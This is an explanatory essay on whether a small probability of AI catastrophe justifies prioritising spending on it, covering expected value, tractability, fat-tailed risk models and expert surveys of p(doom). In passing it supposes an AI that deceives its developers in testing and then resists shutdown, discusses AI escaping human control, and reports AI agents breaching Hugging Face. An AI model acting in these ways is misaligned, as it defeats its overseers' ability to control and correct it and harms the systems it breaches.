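# Small probabilities of AI catastrophe and the allocation of resources

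## What is the argument from a small chance of catastrophe to spending?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. But according to one argument, the exact probability hardly matters so long as it is above zero, because the loss would be so large that even a minute chance justifies putting prevention ahead of other uses of money. Philosophers, economists and charitable funders have debated this argument since the early 2000s. Much of the debate has taken place within effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good.

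In steps, the argument runs:

1. The probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe is greater than zero.
2. The loss in such a catastrophe would be enormous.
3. So the expected loss, meaning the loss multiplied by its probability, is large.
4. So preventing an AI catastrophe should have first call on resources.

Step 1 is very easy to satisfy. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) counted the first atomic bomb test as the first man-made existential risk, because some people at the time worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts it because people have to act on the probabilities that their evidence supports at the time. A great many threats pass step 1 by this standard, so passing it does little to show where money should go.

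Step 2 rests partly on the number of people alive now and partly on the number who might live later. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the biggest loss in value between peace and the 99% war. He thought the loss between the 99% war and the war that kills everyone was bigger, because only extinction also prevents the rest of human history.

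The argument describes what would follow if the probability of an AI catastrophe were tiny. It does not show that the probability is tiny, and many people who have studied the question think it is not. In 2013 Bostrom described estimates of 10–20% as fairly typical for existential risk from all sources this century, while stressing that those figures rest heavily on subjective judgement.

### Expected value and the missing premise

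Home insurance shows how expected value works. Suppose a house is worth $300,000 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a given year. The expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability, so the expected loss is (0.001 × $300,000) + (0.999 × $0) = $300. An owner will usually pay somewhat more than that for cover, because a fire would be ruinous and the premium is not. The owner will probably never have a fire, but buying insurance is still prudent because it makes sense to act on a small probability when the stakes are high enough.

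By the same calculation, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. The argument therefore works up to step 3.

The insurance comparison fails at step 4. An insurer compensates the owner after a fire, but nobody would be left to compensate after an extinction, so money spent on existential risk has to pay for prevention. A smoke alarm is a better comparison. The expected loss from fire is $300 a year, so an alarm that halves the chance of losing the house removes $150 of expected loss a year and is a bargain at $100. A lucky charm at the same price is not worth buying, even though the expected loss is the same, because it does nothing to reduce that loss.

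The argument is missing a premise between steps 3 and 4, something like: *further spending on preventing an AI catastrophe would lower its probability by enough to do more good per dollar than any other use of the money.* No estimate of the danger can establish this premise, because it is about what spending achieves.

Let *p* be the baseline risk, the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes further action (for AI, people often call it "p(doom)"), and let *L* be the loss. Step 3 establishes that *pL* is large. But if some extra spending brings the probability down from *p* to *q*, the benefit of that spending is (*p* − *q*)*L*. The difference *p* − *q* is the marginal risk reduction, the fall in the probability of catastrophe that one more unit of money or work produces. The benefit equals *pL* only if the spending eliminates the risk entirely. Otherwise it can be anywhere below *pL*,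 and it is negative if the work makes catastrophe more likely.

Two more terms help in estimating how much a dollar achieves. Tractability is how much of a problem a given increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already receives. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours combines them with the scale of the problem in a formula, set out in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*:

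good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The three terms are scale, tractability (which 80,000 Hours calls "solvability") and neglectedness. Multiplying them cancels the intermediate units and leaves good done per dollar. A very low value for any one term can therefore offset high values for the other two.

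80,000 Hours itself gives the example of ageing. Ageing accounts for almost two thirds of the world's ill health, very few research institutes work on its underlying causes, and it is certain to happen. If a large expected loss were enough to give a problem priority, ageing would rank near the top. But many scientists believe it is very hard to solve, and 80,000 Hours treats that as a major reason not to work on it now, though the problem's size and neglect might outweigh that reason.

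The benefit of extra spending can depend heavily on tractability. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the baseline risk of AI catastrophe is 1% and the world spends $2 billion a year on reducing it. If doubling that budget would remove a hundredth of the risk, the second $2 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. If doubling it would remove only a ten-thousandth of the risk, the same money lowers the probability by 1 in a million, a hundredth as much. The 80,000 Hours scoring table for tractability covers an even wider range, from problems that doubling the effort would solve completely to problems of which it would solve 0.01%. The organisation says tractability is typically the hardest factor to score, because it means predicting the results of work that nobody has done yet.

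### How the argument developed

The premise about what action achieves was already present in 2002, when Bostrom wrote that the seriousness of a risk depends partly on how likely it is and partly on whether people can do much to change that likelihood. He defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In a list of sudden extinction scenarios, in rough order of likelihood, he ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a simulation in which humanity might be living. He imagined a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device to solve it.

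A year later, in an essay that *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) quotes, Bostrom wrote more bluntly. He called reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they can be expected to produce.

Bostrom's 2013 paper is the fullest statement of the case, and its wording is more careful than that of many later versions. He attached enormous expected value to small reductions in existential risk, rather than to the mere existence of a risk, by multiplying those reductions by the very large number of people who might live in the future. From this he drew a rule of thumb, "maxipok": maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called it a prima facie suggestion at best. His advice to donors was also conditional, and shortening it to "the stakes are astronomical,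 so fund AI safety" omits the condition. He said that donors should concentrate on increasing existential safety if doing so does many orders of magnitude more expected good than the alternatives.

Critics later turned a puzzle known as Pascal's mugging against the argument. In a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of simulated people. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can always name a number of victims large enough to outweigh the low probability. Yudkowsky had no intention of paying, and he thought people would dismiss the threat, but he worried that an AI that multiplied probabilities by stakes might let it override everything else. He had no satisfactory solution and asked his readers for one. Bostrom's short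 2009 dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*, gave the puzzle its best-known philosophical form. In it, the philosopher Blaise Pascal hands over his wallet.

People soon used the name as an objection to spending on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. By December 2015 the objection was familiar enough that Robert Wiblin published a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, arguing that calling AI safety research a Pascal's mugging was not a strong response to it. *Pascal's mugging* (2022), the forum's reference entry, agrees with him. It says that the case for such work does not differ fundamentally from the case for voting in an election, and that people sometimes misapply the label to anything with high stakes, whatever its probability. The comparison with voting helps only if the chance of making a difference is roughly similar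 in both cases, which sceptics doubt.

Both uses of the argument are still current. In April 2026 the writer Cory Doctorow published an essay titled "A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers". The title refers to Pascal's argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God. Feedbagel's *Cory Doctorow's Critique of AI Doomerism* quotes him as calling worry about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy."

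The Effective Altruism Forum post *the basic argument for ai safety* starts from a 1% chance that within a decade people will build technology that humanity might not survive. It argues that such a risk warrants urgent investigation and investment in precautions. This is a much weaker claim than saying the risk should take priority over all other spending, and a society could accept it and still spend most of its money on other things.

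Some recent advocates also state the missing premise outright, which doesn't prove it but lets critics challenge it directly. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* ends its chain of claims with the premise that work on the challenges is "tractable but neglected", and the last of the five premises in its *Loss of control* is similar.

### Three different objections

People who oppose giving priority to AI risk may argue that the risk is negligible, that it is real but little can be done about it, or that it is real and reducible but other uses of money do more good. Evidence against one of these claims is often irrelevant to the others.

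A commenter who replied to *the basic argument for ai safety* made all three objections in a single exchange. On the size of the risk, the commenter put the chance of superintelligent AI in any one decade at far below 1%, arguing that current language models lack abilities such as recognising and efficiently filling gaps in their own skills. Forecasts and evidence about how fast AI is improving are the right kind of reply to this objection. It weakens if the models improve in the ways the commenter thought unlikely.

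The commenter then argued that even if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, safety work would still be a poor investment, because nobody can study the safety of a technology that does not exist and governments do not know what they would be regulating. A high p(doom) does not answer this objection. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% could coherently refuse to donate, believing that no available project would change it, while someone who puts it at 0.1% could donate after finding a project that would.

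The commenter's reason for thinking the problem intractable is somewhat weaker now that safety researchers can examine actual misbehaviour by AI systems. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that OpenAI brought in two outside groups after its own AI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of them, Redwood Research, is a nonprofit that depends on charitable grants. It is much harder to tell how much such an investigation lowers the probability of extinction.

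The remaining objection is that even if AI safety work reduces the risk, the next dollar might do more good if spent on malaria nets or pandemic preparedness. The commenter made a version of this objection, arguing that AI safety is no longer neglected because companies, universities and some governments already take it seriously. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main charitable funders with best guesses at what each gives. These add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting. More than half of the 2026 figure is the $1 billion expected from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, and some of that may go to catastrophic risks other than AI.

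Growth on this scale changes the calculation even if the danger stays the same. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns to spending on a problem most likely diminish logarithmically, which would make the value of an extra dollar inversely proportional to the total already committed. If that holds here and nothing else about the field has changed, tripling the money cuts what the next dollar achieves to about a third.

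More money may be coming. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. That figure covers all giving, and it is unclear how much would go to AI safety. Still, anyone who argued for funding the field in 2020 mainly because it was neglected would need additional reasons now.

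The competing uses of money can also be long-term. *Beyond Existential Risk* accepts that the long-term future matters enormously but rejects maxipok, because some actions improve the future without making catastrophe less likely. In one of its examples, a world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would entrench authoritarian control and so make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If the future without that government is worth *V*, declining to form it gives a 99% chance of *V*, or 0.99*V* in expectation, while forming it gives a certain 0.95*V*. Maxipok therefore favours forming the government, even though declining has the higher expected value.

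## How can many unlikely scenarios add up to a large expected loss?

An expected loss can be large because a catastrophe could happen in many separate ways, whose small probabilities add up, or because the loss would be enormous. Arguments about AI often rely on both, and a mistake in either can change the estimate by several factors of ten.

### Adding up the scenarios

Suppose AI could cause an existential catastrophe in 200 ways, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and that these are independent, so whether one happens doesn't affect the chance of the others. The chance of avoiding any given one is 0.9999, so the chance of avoiding all 200 is 0.9999^200, or about 0.980. The chance that at least one happens is therefore about 2%, a risk that someone would overlook if they dismissed each scenario as too unlikely to matter.

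Overlap between the scenarios lowers the total. If the 200 scenarios are all descriptions of the same event, the total is only 1 in 10,000. A more realistic case is partial overlap. Suppose that every scenario requires an AI system to escape human control, that the chance of an escape is 1 in 100, and that each scenario then has a 1 in 100 chance of following. Each scenario still has an overall probability of 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least one happens falls to 0.87%. If the chance of an escape is instead 1 in 1,000 and each scenario then has a 1 in 10 chance of following, the total is 0.1%.

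Adding the expected losses from overlapping extinction scenarios counts the same deaths more than once, because humanity can go extinct only once. Overlap matters less for most other losses. For example, an insurer that covers a city against two storms may have to pay for both, so it can add the two expected losses whether or not the storms are related.

The assumption that scenarios are independent is hard to defend for AI. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate four sources of danger: AI systems pursuing the wrong objectives, harmful use by people, failures inside organisations, and competitive pressure to deploy systems. They point out that competition may weaken safeguards, organisational failures may give AI systems wider access, and misuse may involve autonomous systems. They give no total probability, because combining the four sources would require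 an explicit model of how they overlap and depend on one another.

One failure can also make another more likely, which can raise the total expected loss. An analyst who estimates each scenario as if everything else were going well will miss this. A long list of scenarios is therefore a reason to take the total seriously, but it doesn't establish how large the total is.

### Chains of required steps

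A scenario may require many things to go wrong in sequence, in which case their probabilities multiply. Ten steps with a 50% chance each have a combined probability of about 1 in 1,000, compared with about 35% if each step has a 90% chance. Each added step can make a story seem more believable, even though it makes the story less likely.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each one is estimated as if all the earlier steps had already happened. For example, an AI system that has deceived its developers throughout testing is probably more likely than an average system to resist being shut down. Using the average system's probability of resisting would make the whole chain look too unlikely.

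The total probability of a catastrophe also depends heavily on whether each step is a further requirement or an alternative route to the same result. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds the probability of an AI catastrophe from four component probabilities. In one illustrative scenario, labelled "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI", the components are 50%, 1%, 1% and 1%, and the total is 0.01%. Multiplying all four would give 0.00005%, 200 times lower. As far as the paper's authors know, nobody has yet asked experts to estimate the four components.

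One step that is easy to leave out is the step from a terrible event to a permanent one. Sienicki and Sienicki count three outcomes as existential: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They then write the total probability as

probability of existential catastrophe = *p*(1 − *Q*) + *r*

where *p* is the probability of a civilisation-scale disaster caused by AI, *Q* is the probability of avoiding all three permanent outcomes if that disaster happens, and *r* is the probability of reaching one of them without such a disaster. With invented figures, a 2% chance of disaster and a 95% chance of avoiding permanent loss afterwards give 0.1%. If there is also a 0.05% chance that people gradually and permanently lose control without any sudden disaster, the total is 0.15%. Someone who stopped at the first figure would have reported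 2%.

Multiplying several probabilities together can still give a high probability of catastrophe. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) start from the ways humanity might survive, such as societies stopping the development of very powerful AI. A catastrophe then requires every one of these "survival stories" to fail. If there are four stories and each has a 50% chance of failing once the previous ones have failed, the probability of catastrophe is about 6%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, it is about 66%.

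This method overestimates the risk if the list omits some ways of surviving, such as the possibility that many powerful AI systems might keep one another in check. Omissions from a list of disasters make the estimate too low instead. Estimating the risk both ways is a useful check, since a large gap between the two answers means that at least one of the lists or its probabilities is wrong.

### Multiplying by the stakes

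The best-known calculation of the stakes comes from Bostrom's 2013 paper. He imagined that humanity stays on Earth with a population of one billion for another billion years. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives if each lasts a century. He then supposed that some action reduces existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point, which is a reduction of 10^−8:

10^16 lives × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

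The action is therefore worth 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom called the population figure conservative because it leaves out space settlement and the possibility of minds that run as software.

Almost all of this value comes from people who do not exist yet. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, the same reduction in risk saves 80 lives in expectation. Whether the action is worth 80 lives or 100 million depends on how much weight future people should get and how many of them there would be. On the number of future people, Thorstad (2023) objects in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that even a small reduction in the total risk over a billion years would require an enormous reduction in the risk per century.

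The 10^−8 in the calculation is a reduction in the probability of catastrophe, such as a fall from 1% to 0.999999%, not the probability itself.

### When the tail dominates the sum

AI might also cause disasters well short of extinction, and a full calculation of expected loss includes them. The tail is the improbable, extreme end of the range of possible losses. It contributes little to the expected loss for some risks and most of it for others.

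A heavy tail is often described by a power law, in which the chance of a loss greater than *x* is proportional to *x*^−*a*. The exponent *a* measures how quickly large losses become rare. We can see which losses matter most by dividing them into bands, each covering losses ten times larger than the band before, such as 1,000 to 10,000 deaths and then 10,000 to 100,000. Moving up one band multiplies the size of the loss by 10 and its probability by 10^−*a*. Each band therefore contributes 10^(1−*a*) times as much to the expected loss as the band below it.

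The table applies this to a risk that could kill anywhere from 1,000 people to 10 billion, a range of seven bands.

| Exponent *a* | Contribution of each band compared with the one below | Share of the expected loss from the top band (1 to 10 billion deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One tenth | 0.00009% |
| 1.5 | About a third | 0.07% |
| 1 | The same | 14% |
| 0.5 | About three times | 68% |

A planner who ignored the worst disasters would still get the expected loss almost exactly right when *a* is 2, but would miss most of it when *a* is 0.5, even though those disasters are the rarest in the range.

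If *a* is 1 or less, each new band adds at least as much as the last, so the expected loss grows without limit unless something caps the size of the loss. The total then depends on the cap. When *a* is 0.5, for example, raising the cap a hundredfold makes the expected loss about ten times larger.

For AI, the cap might be the eight billion people alive now or Bostrom's 10^16 future lives. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the exponent, and extinction may not lie on the same smooth curve as smaller disasters. The power law still shows that the average loss can depend almost entirely on events nobody has observed.

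### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can break down when a catastrophe has no clear upper limit and people must learn its probability from limited evidence. He called this formal result the "dismal theorem".

His model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Future consumption, *C*, is what people have left after subtracting all the damage from climate change, with present consumption set at 1. The model uses a standard formula for how much people benefit from consumption:

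*U*(*C*) = *C*^(1−*η*) ÷ (1 − *η*)

Here *η* measures aversion to risk, and the value of one extra unit of consumption is *C*^−*η*. If *η* is 2, which Weitzman considered plausible, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to those whose consumption is 1% of today's level.

Weitzman then asked how much people would give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. The answer is an average over every possible future, including those where people are nearly destitute and the extra unit is extremely valuable. This average is finite only if the probability of such futures falls quickly enough as they get worse.

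If the growth of consumption follows a bell curve whose spread is known, the probability of a disaster falls fast enough with its size that the average value of an extra unit of consumption is finite. But people have to infer the spread from a limited number of observations. Allowing for that uncertainty replaces the bell curve with a Student-*t* distribution, which looks similar but has fatter tails. In these tails, the probability of a disaster falls only as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially. The exponential rise eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so the average is infinite. More observations move the point where this happens to larger disasters but never remove it.

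Weitzman did not think people would pay an infinite amount, so he kept the answer finite by setting a floor on consumption, below which people die. He tied the floor to something like the value of a statistical life, the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death, but for civilisation as a whole. Under the dismal theorem, as this value rises, the amount people would give up today for a guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit, however much evidence they have.

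One of his numerical examples shows how much depends on this value. He set it at 1,000 times consumption per person and supposed a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With *η* at 2, people would give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid it. The same formula gives 33% if the value is 100 times consumption per person, Weitzman's rough figure for an ordinary statistical life. Nobody knows whether either multiple is close to right for civilisation as a whole.

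Weitzman thought climate change was a real case of this problem. He put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5% and above 20°C at about 1%, based on 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and a rough allowance for further greenhouse gases released by the warming itself. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", but saw their crudeness as part of the problem, because uncertainty about the probabilities fattens the tail of the distribution.

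He also listed other possible catastrophes to which the theorem might apply, including pandemics, asteroids, nanotechnology and "runaway computer systems". His intuition in 2009 was that none of them was nearly as critical as climate change, but he did not analyse computer systems separately.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another leading economist of climate change, accepted that extreme outcomes deserve careful attention but thought the dismal theorem applied to few real problems. He first argued this in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He developed the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) by distinguishing tails that matter somewhat from tails that prevent any answer.

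He illustrated the difference with building codes near an earthquake fault. Suppose planners consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, and ban building within 100 metres of the fault. They then repeat the analysis, including rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the distance levels off, there is a best policy, even if rare earthquakes affect it a lot. The dismal theorem describes the case where the distance keeps rising, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, so there is no best policy.

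The theorem holds only if the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero and the probability of near-zero consumption falls slowly enough. Nordhaus found the first condition unrealistic. It implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid with any chance of hitting Earth, even 10^−1,000,000. He preferred to treat the loss of all consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, just as governments put a finite value on preventing a death.

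Nordhaus tested the second condition against economic history. In a simplified version of the model, where the fat tail applies to consumption instead of its logarithm, the average value of an extra unit stays finite as long as *η* is less than 1 plus the exponent of the tail. He examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe declines were fairly common, and output fell by more than half in 1.1% of cases. But the exponent was about 4.2 for declines of more than about 15%, and about 2.4 for the very worst. Even with the lower exponent, the average would become infinite only if *η* reached about 3.4, well above Weitzman's 2.

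This is good evidence that the theorem does not apply to ordinary economic disasters, but much weaker evidence about a global catastrophe. When one country collapsed during those decades, others could still trade with it and send aid. The historical record also cannot include human extinction, because no one would be left to record it.

Nordhaus also argued that ice-core data put a secure upper limit of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which would rule out an infinite result. Weitzman had already argued that a limit on temperature would not be enough, because the damage at very high temperatures is itself uncertain, and almost unlimited for practical purposes.

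Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, conceded that nobody would spend all of the world's output on preventing climate catastrophe, so the two economists disagreed less about infinity than this exchange might suggest. He argued that removing the infinity requires choosing where to cut off the tail, and that the recommended policy can depend heavily on that choice. The 83% and 33% in his model are both finite, but they would lead to very different budgets. Weitzman wanted economists to keep doing cost-benefit analysis and to be open about how fragile its results are.

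### Ranking policies when every expected loss is unbounded

Some writers take an infinite expected loss as a reason to abandon cost-benefit analysis. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that harm lasting forever is infinite, so any non-zero probability of it makes the expected loss infinite, and no finite benefit could outweigh that loss.

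However, this reasoning applies to every available policy. Suppose that doing nothing carries a 1% chance of an infinite loss. A safety programme might lower that chance to 0.5%, and a reckless programme might raise it to 10%. All three policies have an infinite expected loss, because any nonzero probability multiplied by an infinite loss is infinite. Judged by expected loss, they are therefore equally bad. Banning a technology has the same problem unless the ban has exactly zero chance of leading to ruin by some other route. A ban on genetically modified crops, for example, might slightly increase the risk of a famine that leads to a nuclear war.

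Weitzman recognised this difficulty. He asked how to compare the fat tail of climate change with those of possible remedies, such as nuclear power or deliberately cooling the planet, and said he did not know the full answer. When he compared climate change with genetically modified crops, he had to use ordinary evidence about probabilities. He judged the crops much less dangerous because natural selection has already acted on countless genetic combinations, so artificial genes are unlikely to outcompete wild ones.

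One possible rule is to choose the policy with the lowest probability of an infinite loss. That would put the safety programme first, but it would also rank any reduction in that probability, however small, above every finite good, which is a form of what philosophers call fanaticism.

A better approach is to compare what the policies change. Nordhaus observed that the dismal theorem describes what might happen but includes no policies. He gave the example of asteroids too large for any policy to stop. They might make the expected loss unbounded, but they would not affect which policy is best, because they would do the same damage under every policy.

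A heavy tail strengthens the case for spending only if the spending reduces the losses in the tail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a defence system can deflect medium-sized asteroids but not the largest ones. If an analyst caps the worst possible loss at a fairly low level, the system might reduce the expected loss from 5,000 lives a year to 4,000. With a much higher cap, it might reduce the expected loss from 5,000,000 to 4,999,000. Raising the cap increases the total expected loss, but the system still saves 1,000 lives a year in expectation. A system that could stop the largest asteroids would become more valuable as the cap rose.

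The same is true of the 200 AI scenarios. If they are independent, the 2% chance of extinction amounts to about 160 million expected deaths among people alive today, which is a good reason to look for ways to reduce the risk. But a project that completely prevents one scenario lowers the risk by only about 1 in 10,000, and finding another hundred scenarios would increase the total risk without making that project more effective. If all 200 scenarios depend on an AI system escaping human control, the total risk is smaller, at 0.87%, but a single project that reliably prevented such an escape would remove all of it.

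## Is the probability of an AI catastrophe tiny, and can it be known?

People who argue about AI risk use "tiny" for probabilities that differ enormously. The table shows four probabilities of human extinction on one scale.

| Probability | About as likely as tossing this many heads in a row | Expected deaths among eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 800 million |
| 1% | 7 | 80 million |
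| One in a million | 20 | 8,000 |
| 10^−20 | 66 | Less than a billionth of one death |

One in a million is 100,000 times smaller than 10%, but it is 100 trillion times larger than 10^−20. An argument for ignoring a probability of 10^−20 may therefore not apply to a probability of one in a million.

In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory Lewis argued that one in a million is not small enough to ignore, because people routinely prevent, reduce or insure against risks of that size. American regulators, for example, value a statistical life at about $10 million, so removing a one-in-a-million risk to one person's life is worth $10 to them. A safety rule that does this for a dollar or two per person can easily be worth its cost. By the same calculation, removing a risk of 10^−20 is worth a ten-trillionth of a dollar.

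Some everyday examples are weaker than they look because the small risk recurs so often. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, so a one-in-a-million chance of a crash on each flight would mean dozens of crashes annually, whereas humanity can go extinct only once. Still, many people insure a single holiday against very unlikely events and don't think this is irrational. Lewis's point is about the size of a risk, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley distinguishes from anyone's chance of influencing it.

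### What researchers and forecasters estimate

An estimate of p(doom) is hard to interpret unless we know which outcomes it covers. Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Permanent disempowerment, in which humanity never regains control of its future, is also an existential catastrophe, even if no one dies.

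Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI and founded a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, estimated in a 2023 blog post a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in that period at 46%. A list of expert estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes only the 46%, which a reader could easily mistake for a chance of extinction. Christiano has since become more worried about timing. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

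The research group AI Impacts runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. Its latest results, published in 2026, cover 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences and answered in 2024. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that over half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to extinction or to a comparably lasting and drastic loss of human power. The median answer was therefore at least 10%, but this figure doesn't separate extinction from loss of power. Alexander thinks the figures would probably be higher now.

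In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the previous survey, which 2,778 people answered in October 2023. Those who answered the same basic question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The researchers asked other respondents specifically about people failing to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%, even though this is only one way AI could cause the catastrophe. Concern may well have risen between 2023 and 2024, but the gap between 5% and 10% is no larger than the difference a change of wording made in 2023.

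Only about 15% of the researchers the team contacted in 2023 took part, so the sample could be unusually worried or relaxed about AI. Grace and colleagues found similar response rates across most of the groups they compared, which is reassuring about the characteristics they could observe, but worried people may still have been keener to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the leader of the surveys argues that people underestimate how robust the method is because they misunderstand it.

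Self-selection can produce very high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from an audience at Harvard University who answered a slightly modified version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. The respondents had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so their answers are weak evidence of what experts or the public think.

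Forecasters with good records on ordinary questions have tended to give lower figures than AI experts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records, and 80 experts made forecasts, exchanged arguments in teams, and revised their answers. In the results, published in 2023, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2% and 12%.

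Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is nearly 4,000 times one in a million. It also predates most of the recent progress in AI, which this group underestimated. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. But when the institute checked the forecasts that had come due, it found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy and how worried they were about extinction. So the missed forecasts are a good reason to distrust the group's timelines, but a weaker reason to think its extinction figure is too low.

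A follow-up project in 2023 tested whether the two sides disagreed because they had not heard each other's arguments. The institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics read and debate for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The medians were much closer for a broader category, very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. So a good part of their disagreement was about how soon AI might become dangerous.

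The Forecasting Research Institute's newest panel doesn't show how much those views have changed. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers an April and May 2026 survey about the pace of AI progress and its effects on American life over 20 years. Assuming that AI surpasses strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century, the median expert expected this to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates concern AI's capabilities, so someone could accept them and put the chance of extinction at either 0.1% or 30%.

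Several researchers at leading AI companies now give estimates of 10% or more for extinction itself. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade above 10%, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, with no stated deadline, and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern deep learning, is near the bottom of the range, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his estimate as below 0.01%. Scribner quotes him saying more recently, and less precisely, that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

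Some critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful or to win favourable regulation. Alexander replies that most of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey are academics with no company affiliation, and that people such as Hubinger's former colleague Jacob Coxon gave up valuable shares when they resigned over the danger. Commercial interest also doesn't predict opinion very well, since LeCun, a sceptic, runs a $3 billion AI company. Alexander's evidence answers the charge of bad faith, but it doesn't show whether people who choose to work on AI safety were more worried than average to begin with.

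### Pinker and Alexander

In the autumn of 2026, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander argued publicly about whether to take the high estimates seriously. Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate on 20 September. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), saying that debates reward showmanship, but he restated his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander answered in October, and Pinker replied at much greater length in November.

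Pinker accepts that AI is dangerous in some ways. His oldest objection to the extinction scenarios, set out in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, is that they confuse intelligence with motivation. Evolution gave humans a drive to dominate, he argues, but an engineer who builds a problem-solving machine has no reason to give it one. He also finds it incoherent to imagine a machine clever enough to take over the world yet so stupid that it turns people into paperclips because somebody asked it to make paperclips.

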